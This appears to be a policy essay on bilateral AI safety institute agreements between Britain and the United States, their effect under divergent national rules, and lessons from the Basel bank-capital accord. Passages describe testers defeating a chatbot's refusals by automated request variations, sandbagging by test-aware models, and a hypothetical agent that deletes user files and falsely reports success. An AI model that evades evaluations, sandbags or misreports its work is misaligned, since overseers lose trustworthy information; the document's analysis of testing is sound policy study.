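# Bilateral agreements between AI safety institutes and their effect when countries regulate AI differently

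## The institutes, their agreements and the rules around them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. Since 2024, several governments or their institutes have signed bilateral agreements under which the institutes share methods and findings, and sometimes test the same model together. Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which state what the two sides intend to do but normally have no legal force.

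The standard case is the April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States that their institutes would work together on testing frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of the companies that build such models are American, and even Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, has an American parent company, so Britain is mostly a customer. The same companies also sell in the European Union and work in California, both of which have binding AI laws. Their Chinese competitors answer to the Chinese government. Such differences in what developers must do and who can enforce it are usually called regulatory divergence. Can an agreement between two testing bodies change how a company builds its models when neither can give the company orders and other governments impose different requirements?

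AI may also spread faster than institutes can develop shared tests. Its use spreads among people, firms and countries (diffusion of use), and the leading model's abilities spread to other developers (diffusion of capability). Some of those developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If an agreement takes a year to produce a shared test, other developers may already have copied the abilities of the model it was designed to test.

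### What the institutes do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the new body three tasks: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers check whether the model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They try to break its safeguards, such as the refusals and filters its developer has added. They also look for signs that it could deceive its operators or copy itself out of their control.

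According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four of the institute's experts spent part of a day in May asking a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. It refused, so they ran a program that sent it thousands of variations of the request until it complied. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

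The institute does not approve anything. Like others of its kind, it produces knowledge, and the developer decides what to do with it. The department wrote at the start that the institute was "not a regulator", that it would not label any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The department also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do.

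### AISI in Britain

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had launched earlier in 2023. The New York Times traces the idea to a meeting in Downing Street that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

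The UK's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister can change its remit without asking Parliament. This happened in February 2025, when Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee by letter that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute (AISI under either name). He wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the remit, because the 2023 plan had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the first things to evaluate. Kyle also widened the remit by telling the institute to take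 a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed.

AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including people who held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times found that pay below the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year, and that many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

### CAISI in the United States

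The American institute was originally called the US AI Safety Institute and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its existing agreements with companies use the name CAISI, which remains easier to follow across the years.

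CAISI is supposed to be the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested, but its own position is less stable than that role suggests. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, that his successor resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also acting director. Former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

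Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Foreign institutes face a more basic difficulty, since they need to know who can speak for CAISI and for how long.

The center has also stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance on method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked in November for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a task. A partner can learn how the Americans test from a document like that, but not what they have found.

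In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). To become law, the bill would still need approval from both chambers and the president.

### The money

Comparisons of the two budgets tend to use £360 million for AISI and $10 million for CAISI. Both figures appeared in The New York Times in May 2026, which converted the British sum to about $480 million. It would be careless to conclude from these figures that the British institute has 48 times as much money.

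The two sums cover different periods. The $10 million is an annual allocation, as the Associated Press confirms. The New York Times gives no period for the £360 million, but it cannot be annual, because the Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's yearly budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, or £60 million at the same exchange rate. £360 million would cover six years at that level, twice as long as the institute has existed, so it is most plausibly a multi-year total that includes money not yet spent.

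It is also out of date. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports the same sum from the Budget itself. Neither gives the years it covers. If all of it is added to the earlier funding, the British total rises to £480 million. The fair comparison is still yearly spending, where Britain spent about eight times as much as the United States before the increase. The United States hosts most of the frontier developers but spends far less on its testing institute than Britain, which has to ask for access.

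### Access to unreleased models

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it, happens in Britain only if the developer agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, so it relies on their goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. Even legislation might not be enough, because Parliament can most easily set conditions on what a company sells in Britain, and an unreleased model is not yet on sale anywhere.

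Companies agree partly because governments know things that companies do not. The department argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests touching on national security, since these need very sensitive knowledge. A company has few other ways to find out whether its model would help to build a weapon. It also gets skilled attackers who report the vulnerabilities they find, and presumably some goodwill from the government. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access.

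Access to models depends on the goodwill of governments as well as developers, and that goodwill can run out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access after 17 days.

An institute needs access to a developer's model early enough for the results to matter. It often needs a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals hide what the model could do if someone got past them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. AISI likewise ran its latest published cyber test without the usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'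 UK cybersecurity test* (2026). To judge the safeguards, testers also need the version that the public will get.

They also need time. The cyber test took five months to design, build and secure, and one of the two OpenAI models that solved it did so in just over five hours. If an institute gets a new model a few days before release, it can do little more than run the tests it already has.

Developers give AISI's researchers no information about how the leading models are trained and created, according to The New York Times. The researchers study the finished product from outside, so they are poorly placed to influence the choices made while a model is being built.

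None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download without an agreement with the maker. AISI has measured the hacking skills of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the tests then come after publication, when nobody can recall the model.

### The agreements

The British plan of 2023 already contained the seed of the bilateral agreements. It promised to share test results with other countries where the models would be in use, so far as this was safe, and it referred to what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. The main agreements of the next two years were these:

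- **April 2024, United Kingdom and United States:** an MoU between the two governments on joint work by their institutes, including at least one joint test.
- **May 2024, United Kingdom and Canada:** a partnership to share expertise and exchange staff.
- **November 2024, United Kingdom and Singapore:** a memorandum of cooperation on safety research and testing.
- **September 2025, United States and United Kingdom:** the Technology Prosperity Deal, an MoU covering several technologies, with a part on cooperation between CAISI and AISI.
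- **October 2025, United States and Japan, and United States and South Korea:** two similar technology deals, each with a part on cooperation between CAISI and the partner's institute.

Britain or the United States is a party to every one of these agreements, and China is a party to none. By 2025 the United States had also stopped treating safety testing as a subject for a separate agreement and included it in a package with quantum computing and other technologies. This may give safety testing more political weight, or it may mean that cooperation on testing fails if the rest of the package does.

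These agreements are easy to confuse with the International Network, through which many institutes work together on how to measure AI systems. National institutes launched it in November 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. The New York Times includes China and India among the countries that have one, though neither was a founding member of the network. Institutes can also adopt the same methods without an agreement. For example, several other national institutes already use Inspect, the testing software that AISI gives away.

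Unlike agreements between institutes, agreements between an institute and a company give testers access to models. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. AISI has a research MoU with Google DeepMind. An MoU between the UK and the US can commit their institutes to work together on a model, but each institute still needs the developer to provide it.

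Treaties, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, bind states under international law. The agreements listed above are not treaties. They also do not establish mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. Having a model tested by AISI gives its developer no legal permission anywhere.

### The rules around them

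The European Union has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and the Commission can fine them, so the EU's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is also a regulator. Some firms may follow the EU's rules worldwide because making a different product for each market costs more, a tendency known as the Brussels effect.

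The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. The federal government relies on companies' agreements with CAISI and on a voluntary safety pact of September 2026, in which Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor this. But a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and New York has passed a similar law.

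Britain has no frontier AI law either, and leaves AI mostly to sector regulators, with AISI as adviser and tester. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which AISI warned him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he wants the G20 countries, during Britain's presidency in 2027, to agree on a compact on principles that include independent verification of AI development.

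China regulates AI through binding rules applied service by service. Before launching a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Political content weighs heavily in that review, and British and American institutes have no part in it.

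## How an agreement between two countries could change AI development

AISI and CAISI could carry out their agreement in full, testing a model together, writing up the method and sending staff to each other's offices, without any developer building anything differently. Both governments could still fairly call this a success. Researchers who study international agreements met this problem long ago, mostly in work on pollution and arms control, so they distinguish three meanings of "effective".

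### Output, outcome and impact

Output is what the members of an agreement produce, such as regulations, reports and offices. Outcome is a change in the behaviour of the people or firms that caused the problem. Impact is a change in the problem itself, such as cleaner air. *The performance of international organizations* (2016) draws the same distinctions and argues that output has advantages for comparing many organisations systematically. Finding out whether AI has become safer requires looking at outcome and impact. For a testing agreement, the output is shared methods and joint reports, the outcome is a change in how developers train, guard or release their models, and the impact is less harm from weapons, cyberattacks or systems that act against their operators' wishes.

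An agreement can change behaviour without reducing harm. Oran Young's *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011) reviews three decades of research on environmental agreements and the bodies that run them. In one set of 37 cases, half changed behaviour, but only 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. These percentages do not carry over to bilateral AI agreements, because environmental agreements usually have many members. The gap between them is still a reason not to assume that an AI agreement that changes behaviour also reduces harm.

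Young also gives a formula for effectiveness, E:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no agreement, and CO is the best result the parties could have reached together. In an invented example, developers would have fixed 40 of every 100 serious flaws without the agreement, they fix 55 with it, and they could fix at most 90. The agreement adds 15 fixes out of a possible 50, so E is 15 divided by 50, or 0.3.

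Young concedes that the formula is hard to apply. With AI, the hardest term to estimate is NR, because developers test their own models and also hire outside testers, who would have found some of the same flaws. If an institute reports a weakness and the company repairs it, that is evidence that the institute was useful, but not that the weakness would otherwise have reached the public.

Two of Young's findings favour a modest, non-binding agreement. The evidence he reviews does not support the common belief that states comply better with legally binding agreements, and governments often accept weaker terms to make an agreement binding. He also attributes a sizeable share of the success of environmental agreements to work other than regulation, including producing knowledge about the problem. The work done under a memorandum on testing is largely of this kind. However, a government that signs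 an environmental agreement can usually pass a law binding its own polluters, whereas a testing institute cannot bind developers, so both signatories can fully comply with a memorandum without changing what companies do.

### Why keeping a promise proves little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states' good record of keeping agreements does not show that enforcement matters little, because states choose which agreements to sign and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They were responding to scholars they called the managerial school, who had concluded from this record that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues agreed with these scholars that states mostly keep their agreements, that hardly anyone punishes those that do not, and that most breaches come from vague wording or lack of capacity.

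Downs and colleagues use the analogy of a school orchestra whose rehearsal budget has shrunk. A school board member counts the wrong notes at its concerts, finds no more than at a better-funded school, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't interpret the number of mistakes without knowing how difficult the music was. For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, which Downs and colleagues measure by how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

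Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, as a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% illustrates. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff up while the other cut. The only deterrent is that the injured country will raise its tariff again for a while. In the model, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same pattern holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

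The historical record gives Downs and colleagues some support. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty let both superpowers increase their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade agreements became deeper as their enforcement became stronger. The ozone case is disputed, though. Young lists the ozone agreements among those that researchers widely regard as effective. Downs and colleagues also admit that several arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made real cuts without providing for enforcement, although they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this.

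By this argument, even a perfect record of exchanging methods is weak evidence that an agreement changed what AI testing institutes do. They want to exchange methods anyway, and several already use AISI's software without any agreement that obliges them to. The exchange may still be useful. Downs and colleagues limit their claim about enforcement to situations in which a party gains by cheating. When the parties want the same result and only have to settle the details, such as a common format for test results, an agreement can work without any threat of punishment.

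Times when a government has to do something it would rather not do reveal more about the depth of an agreement than a year of successful workshops. The government might have to let foreign testers examine a model before its own agencies have finished, or press a domestic company to delay a profitable release. The White House faced the first choice in September 2026 and put its own agencies first for 17 days.

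### The steps from access to a safer model

Testing under an agreement improves a model only if an institute gets access to it, the institute's testers find a flaw and report it to the developer, and the developer fixes it before release. If any of these steps fails, the public gets the same model it would have got without the agreement. If they all succeed, that model improves, but other models improve only if their developers adopt the test that found the flaw.

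Either a developer or its government can block a foreign institute's access to the developer's models. An agreement can help by assuring the developer that the institute will protect its secrets, or by giving the institute support within the developer's government. It can also make access more fragile. If a British institute has access to American models because the two governments are on good terms, an unrelated dispute between them may end the arrangement.

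Testers can miss dangerous abilities when they have too little time or the wrong version of the model, and now also because of how the model behaves during testing. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists evaluation awareness among the behaviours that have become a major challenge to safety testing. A model that can tell it is being tested may perform below its real level on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing one system at a time leaves another gap. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a group of AI agents with different skills might do together what none of them can do alone. Evaluating each agent separately would not reveal this.

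A second institute is most obviously useful for finding flaws that the first one misses. Suppose each institute finds half the serious flaws in a model. If one institute's misses are independent of the other's, together they find 75%. But if they run the same test in the same way, both find the same half. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they also make both teams more likely to overlook the same flaws. The institutes would therefore catch more under an agreement that left each of them some tests of its own than under one that harmonised everything.

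An institute may be unable to tell a developer everything about a flaw, even when the developer wants to hear it. For example, a test for help with biological weapons may contain information that the institute cannot give to company staff who lack security clearance. Sharing the finding with the partner institute is even harder. The developer may have supplied the model on condition that nobody else sees the results, and an agreement between governments does not cancel that condition. Governments can agree beforehand which findings they will share, so that nobody has to negotiate in the week before a release.

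The developer then has to decide whether a repair is worth the delay. A company in a race loses ground by delaying, while most of the benefit of preventing a cyberattack goes to other people. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This limits what an agreement can achieve if it mainly produces better methods. A repair can also be superficial. If the developer only blocks the prompts that the testers used, an attacker can find different ones, so the institute needs time to test again.

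Testing may also change a developer's behaviour even when the institute finds nothing. A developer that expects government experts to attack its model has a reason to attack it first and fix any weaknesses it finds. Those fixes will not appear in the institute's report or its count of successes. This effect could be large, but it is hard to distinguish from the care the company would have taken anyway.

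Getting other developers to adopt a test is the cheapest step when the institutes can publish it, and developers may welcome a method they did not have to pay for. They are less likely to use the test if it is slow, if it tends to give unfavorable results, or if no customer or regulator asks for the result. The institutes cannot publish the most sensitive tests, because a full description of a test for weapons knowledge would contain some of that knowledge.

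### Two kinds of public good

Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. The usual assumption was that the total supply is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If X is the amount available to everyone and x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions, then:

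- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- **Weakest link:** X = the smallest of the contributions
- **Best shot:** X = the largest of the contributions

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to relations between countries. According to Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009), his cases include an asteroid-deflection system, which one capable country could build for everyone, and polio eradication, which needs every country to take part.

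Knowledge of how to test an AI model is close to a best-shot good. Once one team has worked out how to measure whether a model can attack a computer network, other teams can use the method, and ten mediocre methods would not add up to a good one. Two capable institutes can therefore supply much of the testing knowledge that other countries need, so it matters little that a bilateral agreement has only two members. Restraint on a dangerous capability, however, is close to a weakest-link good. If five developers stop their models from helping with a cyberattack and a sixth does not, an attacker can use the sixth developer's model.

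Hirshleifer's result suggests that governments have less incentive to supply knowledge than to exercise restraint. He found that people undersupply best-shot goods, such as defense against an asteroid, more severely than ordinary public goods, because each capable country can hope that another will pay. They undersupply weakest-link goods, such as the island's dykes, less severely, because anyone who neglects a dyke lowers everybody's protection, including their own. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people making contributions in turn, and the experiments strongly confirmed it. So two institutes could supply testing methods to the world, but each has some reason to leave the expense to the other. The United States spends about an eighth as much on its institute as Britain does, which is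 consistent with either free riding or low interest. An agreement that divides the work gives each side less excuse to wait for the other.

The reassuring part of Hirshleifer's result applies less well to AI. An islander who leaves the dyke low gets flooded himself, but a developer that releases a capability its rivals are holding back gains customers, at least until something goes wrong, and may bear little of the damage. Barrett covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters, and the distinction makes sense here. Eradicating polio mostly requires helping countries that lack the means, while restraint also requires dealing with those that would profit from abandoning it.

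Restraint is also not a perfect weakest link. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) allows for intermediate cases, in which a low contribution does more damage than in a simple sum but does not cancel all the others. If five developers are careful and a sixth is not, the five can still reduce the number of attackers who succeed. The sixth model is less dangerous if it is expensive, closely monitored and available only to known customers than if it is free to download.

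Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful about getting everyone to comply. He thinks governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips. Under his plan, countries without an approved system of AI regulation could not import the chips. This would give outsiders a reason to join that a testing agreement doesn't, because an institute has no chips to withhold. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made frontier training cheaper. The plan would also control the training of the largest models more easily than it would stop smaller models from later gaining the same abilities.

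#### When outsiders ignore the test

Knowledge and restraint are harder to separate when the institutes produce an excellent test and developers outside the partnership ignore it. The best shot has succeeded by Hirshleifer's definition, because the knowledge exists and anyone may use it, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on the flaw the test detects.

Suppose a test shows that an AI agent deletes its user's files and reports success when it cannot finish a task. Five of six developers use the test and fix the fault. Their customers are safer whatever the sixth developer does, so the total protection is roughly the sum of what each developer adds by adopting the test. Now suppose the test instead measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The five developers strengthen their safeguards, but the person who wants the weapon goes to the sixth. The test then loses most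 of its protective value, even though it is as good and as freely available as before.

If the sixth developer publishes an open-weight model, the institutes can run the test themselves, as AISI has done with DeepSeek V4-Pro. They cannot withdraw the model, but they can tell hospitals, banks and software companies which attacks to expect. If the developer keeps its model closed and refuses access, the institutes can learn only what an ordinary customer could. The best-shot description therefore fits the invention of a test much better than its use.

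### Could a local test have worldwide effects?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect in 2012, set out five conditions for it in her 2020 book of the same name. The market must be too big for firms to abandon. The regulator must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules, and it must choose strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, typically consumers. It must also be impractical or expensive for firms to make a different product for each market. If any condition is missing, firms can leave, ignore the rule, or comply with it only where they must.

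A voluntary testing agreement between Britain and the United States does not make access to their very large combined market depend on testing, so a company can skip the test and still sell to every customer in both countries. The institutes have the expertise of a good regulator but not its power. It is hard to assess how strict the tests are because they have no pass mark, and the developer decides how to respond to the results. Testing also depends on the developer's willingness to hand over a model, rather than on consumers, who stay where they are.

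The agreement comes closest to meeting the fifth condition. Training a frontier model is expensive, so if a developer removes a dangerous tendency by retraining, it will probably sell the improved model everywhere. Filters around the model are easier to vary by country, so a fix to a filter may stay local. A British finding could therefore improve a product used in Brazil if the developer chooses to act on it. In Bradford's theory, the law forces the first change and the economics of production spread it to other countries. Under a testing agreement, the same economics can spread a change, but the agreement doesn't force the developer to make one.

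Bradford also describes how other countries copy EU rules into their own law. Something similar could happen in reverse if another government's regulator, with binding powers, required developers to use a test that two voluntary institutes had designed. The agreement would then influence AI development through that government's law, and it would be hard to tell how much of the effect came from the agreement and how much from the law.

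Regulatory arbitrage tends to have the opposite effect. A firm that faces strict rules in one place moves the activity to a place with lighter ones, or threatens to, and governments may relax their rules to keep the activity. Banks have this incentive when capital rules differ between countries. An AI developer might train its model abroad, release it first where nobody asks for an assessment, or withhold it from the strict market.

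Some writers think such competition is healthy. The Federalist Society's *Domestic Regulation and International Trade* disputes the idea of a race to the bottom and argues that the regulatory changes that trade causes generally raise national welfare. It uses the economist Charles Tiebout's model, in which people choose among communities with different combinations of taxes and services. This reasoning is strongest when a country that chooses light rules also bears the consequences. It is weaker for an AI model that can help with cyberattacks, because the victims may be far from the country that welcomed its developer.

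A voluntary test gives firms little reason to relocate, since refusing it is easier than moving. But a developer can still practice a milder form of arbitrage by taking its model to whichever institute it expects to be quicker or less strict. If the two institutes agree to share their findings, the developer gains less by choosing between them, though it can still refuse testing by both.

### A calculation with invented numbers

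The following figures are illustrative and measure nothing. Imagine 100 frontier releases. The institutes test 70% of them before release, half of those tests find a serious flaw, and developers fix 80% of the flaws in time. For simplicity, each flawed model has one such flaw:

0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.28

So 28 of the 100 releases improve, although each rate looks reasonable on its own. Raising the access rate by ten percentage points would bring the total to 32, and raising the share of flaws that get fixed by ten points would bring it to between 31 and 32. If better testing raised the share of tests that find a flaw by ten points, the total would be between 33 and 34. The same rise could occur because the models had become worse, in which case the extra repairs would be less encouraging. The calculation assumes that untested models resemble tested ones, which is doubtful if the most careless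 developers are the ones that refuse testing.

The 28 improved releases are the result of all the testing, and only some of them are due to the agreement. Suppose that without the agreement the institutes would have tested 60% of releases and found a serious flaw in 45% of those, and that the same share of flaws would have been fixed. About 22 releases would then have improved anyway, so the agreement accounts for roughly six. Downs and colleagues ask for this comparison.

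How long the improvement lasts again depends on the type of flaw. Suppose a capability is dangerous for 24 months, until defenders catch up, and an untested rival model matches it after five months. Safeguards on the first model then protect the public for five of those 24 months, or about a fifth of the period. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. With those lags, the safeguards would protect the public for between an eighth and a half of the period.

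The 24 months needed to repair the vulnerable programs matter as much as the five-month delay. If software companies could finish the repairs within six months, the delay would cover most of the dangerous period. A warning from the institutes might speed up the repairs, so the same test result could help the defenders more than the developer.

When a fault is specific to one model, a fix stays useful for as long as people use that model, and for longer if the developer carries it over to the next one. For example, if a developer fixes an agent that deletes its users' files, a rival's release five months later does not bring the fault back.

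## What earlier bilateral agreements on banks, products and aircraft achieved

Long before AI, governments made bilateral safety agreements on how to measure a bank's strength, whose inspections of medicine factories to trust and which authority should examine a new aircraft. Regulators in all three fields could already keep a bank, a medicine or an aircraft out of their own market, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. The results still varied. The agreement on banks spread around the world within a few years, recognition of medicine inspections took two decades, and European regulators temporarily stopped relying on their American partners after two air crashes.

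### How a deal on bank capital spread

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its owners rather than its depositors and lenders. It absorbs losses, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail, but capital is expensive. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) compares two banks that each hold $100 in assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If the shareholders of both demand a 50% return, the first bank must earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. A government that makes its banks safer by requiring more capital therefore puts them at a disadvantage unless other governments do the same.

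By the early 1980s, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not make their debt payments. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund, whose loans would help such countries pay the banks, but in return it wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that their foreign rivals, especially the Japanese, had looser rules. Congress therefore also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to seek an international agreement.

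The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the main industrial countries met, was the natural place to negotiate. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, presented his plan there in March 1984. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) repeats an insider's recollection that the members reacted with "a yawn". The Bank of England was more interested. It had published a system for weighting bank assets by risk in 1980, according to its *International Financial Regulation and Stability*, and it supervised banks in London, the European financial centre with the most American banks. After about three months of talks, the United States and Britain announced an agreed proposal on 8 January 1987.

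The core of the proposal was a common way to calculate a bank's capital ratio:

Ratio = C / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

C is capital, each A is an amount the bank has lent or otherwise put at risk, and each w is a weight for how risky that kind of lending is. A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100%, while a $100 loan to another bank for less than a year had a weight of 25%. A bank with both loans would have $125 in weighted assets and, at the 8% minimum the Basel Committee later chose, would need $10 of capital.

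Britain and the United States reached their agreement on bank capital without settling every difference. They disagreed about whether certain kinds of shares and long-term debt counted as capital, so they put the disputed items in a separate class and capped it at half of the undisputed capital. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) also left some risk weights different. British export loans with a government guarantee had a weight of zero, while comparable American claims had a weight of 25%. The two sides did not set a minimum capital ratio either. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England promised that one would follow and hoped that Japan and other countries would adopt the same approach.

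#### Bringing in Japan

Japanese banks did more than a third of international lending in the mid-1980s, and seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese. The Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, and they saw the proposal as a threat to shut them out. Blom reports that the United States postponed licences for several Japanese banks that wanted to enter its market.

The hardest question was how to treat Japanese banks' large stakes in other companies. The shares had risen far above the price the banks had paid, and Japan wanted to count 70% of these unrealised gains as capital. The Americans and British objected because share prices can fall. In September 1987 the three countries settled on 45%, which Japanese bankers thought was workable because the Tokyo stock market was booming.

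The remaining members of the Basel Committee then negotiated over a plan whose outline the three largest financial powers had already fixed. A Swiss central banker complained that this could damage countries' willingness to cooperate. The committee published a draft in December 1987, and the central bank governors approved the Basel Accord in July 1988. The American agencies put off final action on the bilateral version until more countries joined (Lichtenstein, 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*). The agreement between London and Washington mattered mostly as a draft that others could amend, and as a warning of what might happen to banks whose governments stayed out.

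#### Shared concern or market power?

Kapstein attributes the accord to changes in the banking market, shared knowledge of the risks and leadership by powerful states. In his account, all governments wanted sound banks, but each was tempted to loosen its rules to attract business, and Britain and the United States led the effort to resolve this conflict. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that the accord offered joint gains. They argue that American politicians proposed it to solve a domestic political problem and wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to make the old arrangement unavailable.

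The delayed licences fit Oatley and Nabors' explanation, but the 45% concession fits it less well. Blom thinks other countries did more than defer to American preferences, and cites off-the-record interviews from the 1990s that contradict the claim that the United States succeeded in pushing costs onto its competitors. The Japanese finance ministry also had its own reasons to take part, since foreign pressure can help a regulator do something that its own industry resists. It had been trying to get its banks to hold more capital, and during the negotiations it warned them the terms might be severe, so that they would raise money early.

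Each explanation is probably right about a different stage. Britain and the United States could agree in three months because they worried about the same risks and already had similar ideas about how to measure them. But most members of the Basel Committee had also worried about falling capital in 1984 and had ignored Volcker, and they moved when staying out of an agreement threatened to become expensive.

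#### What the banks did next

Few non-binding agreements have changed behaviour as widely as the accord did. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* records that virtually every country with active international banks introduced the standard, and that by September 1993 the large international banks of the original members met it. No international body could punish a country that refused. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how much it makes its members change. By that definition, the accord was deep for some banks but shallow for relatively well-capitalised ones, which already held about the 8% minimum.

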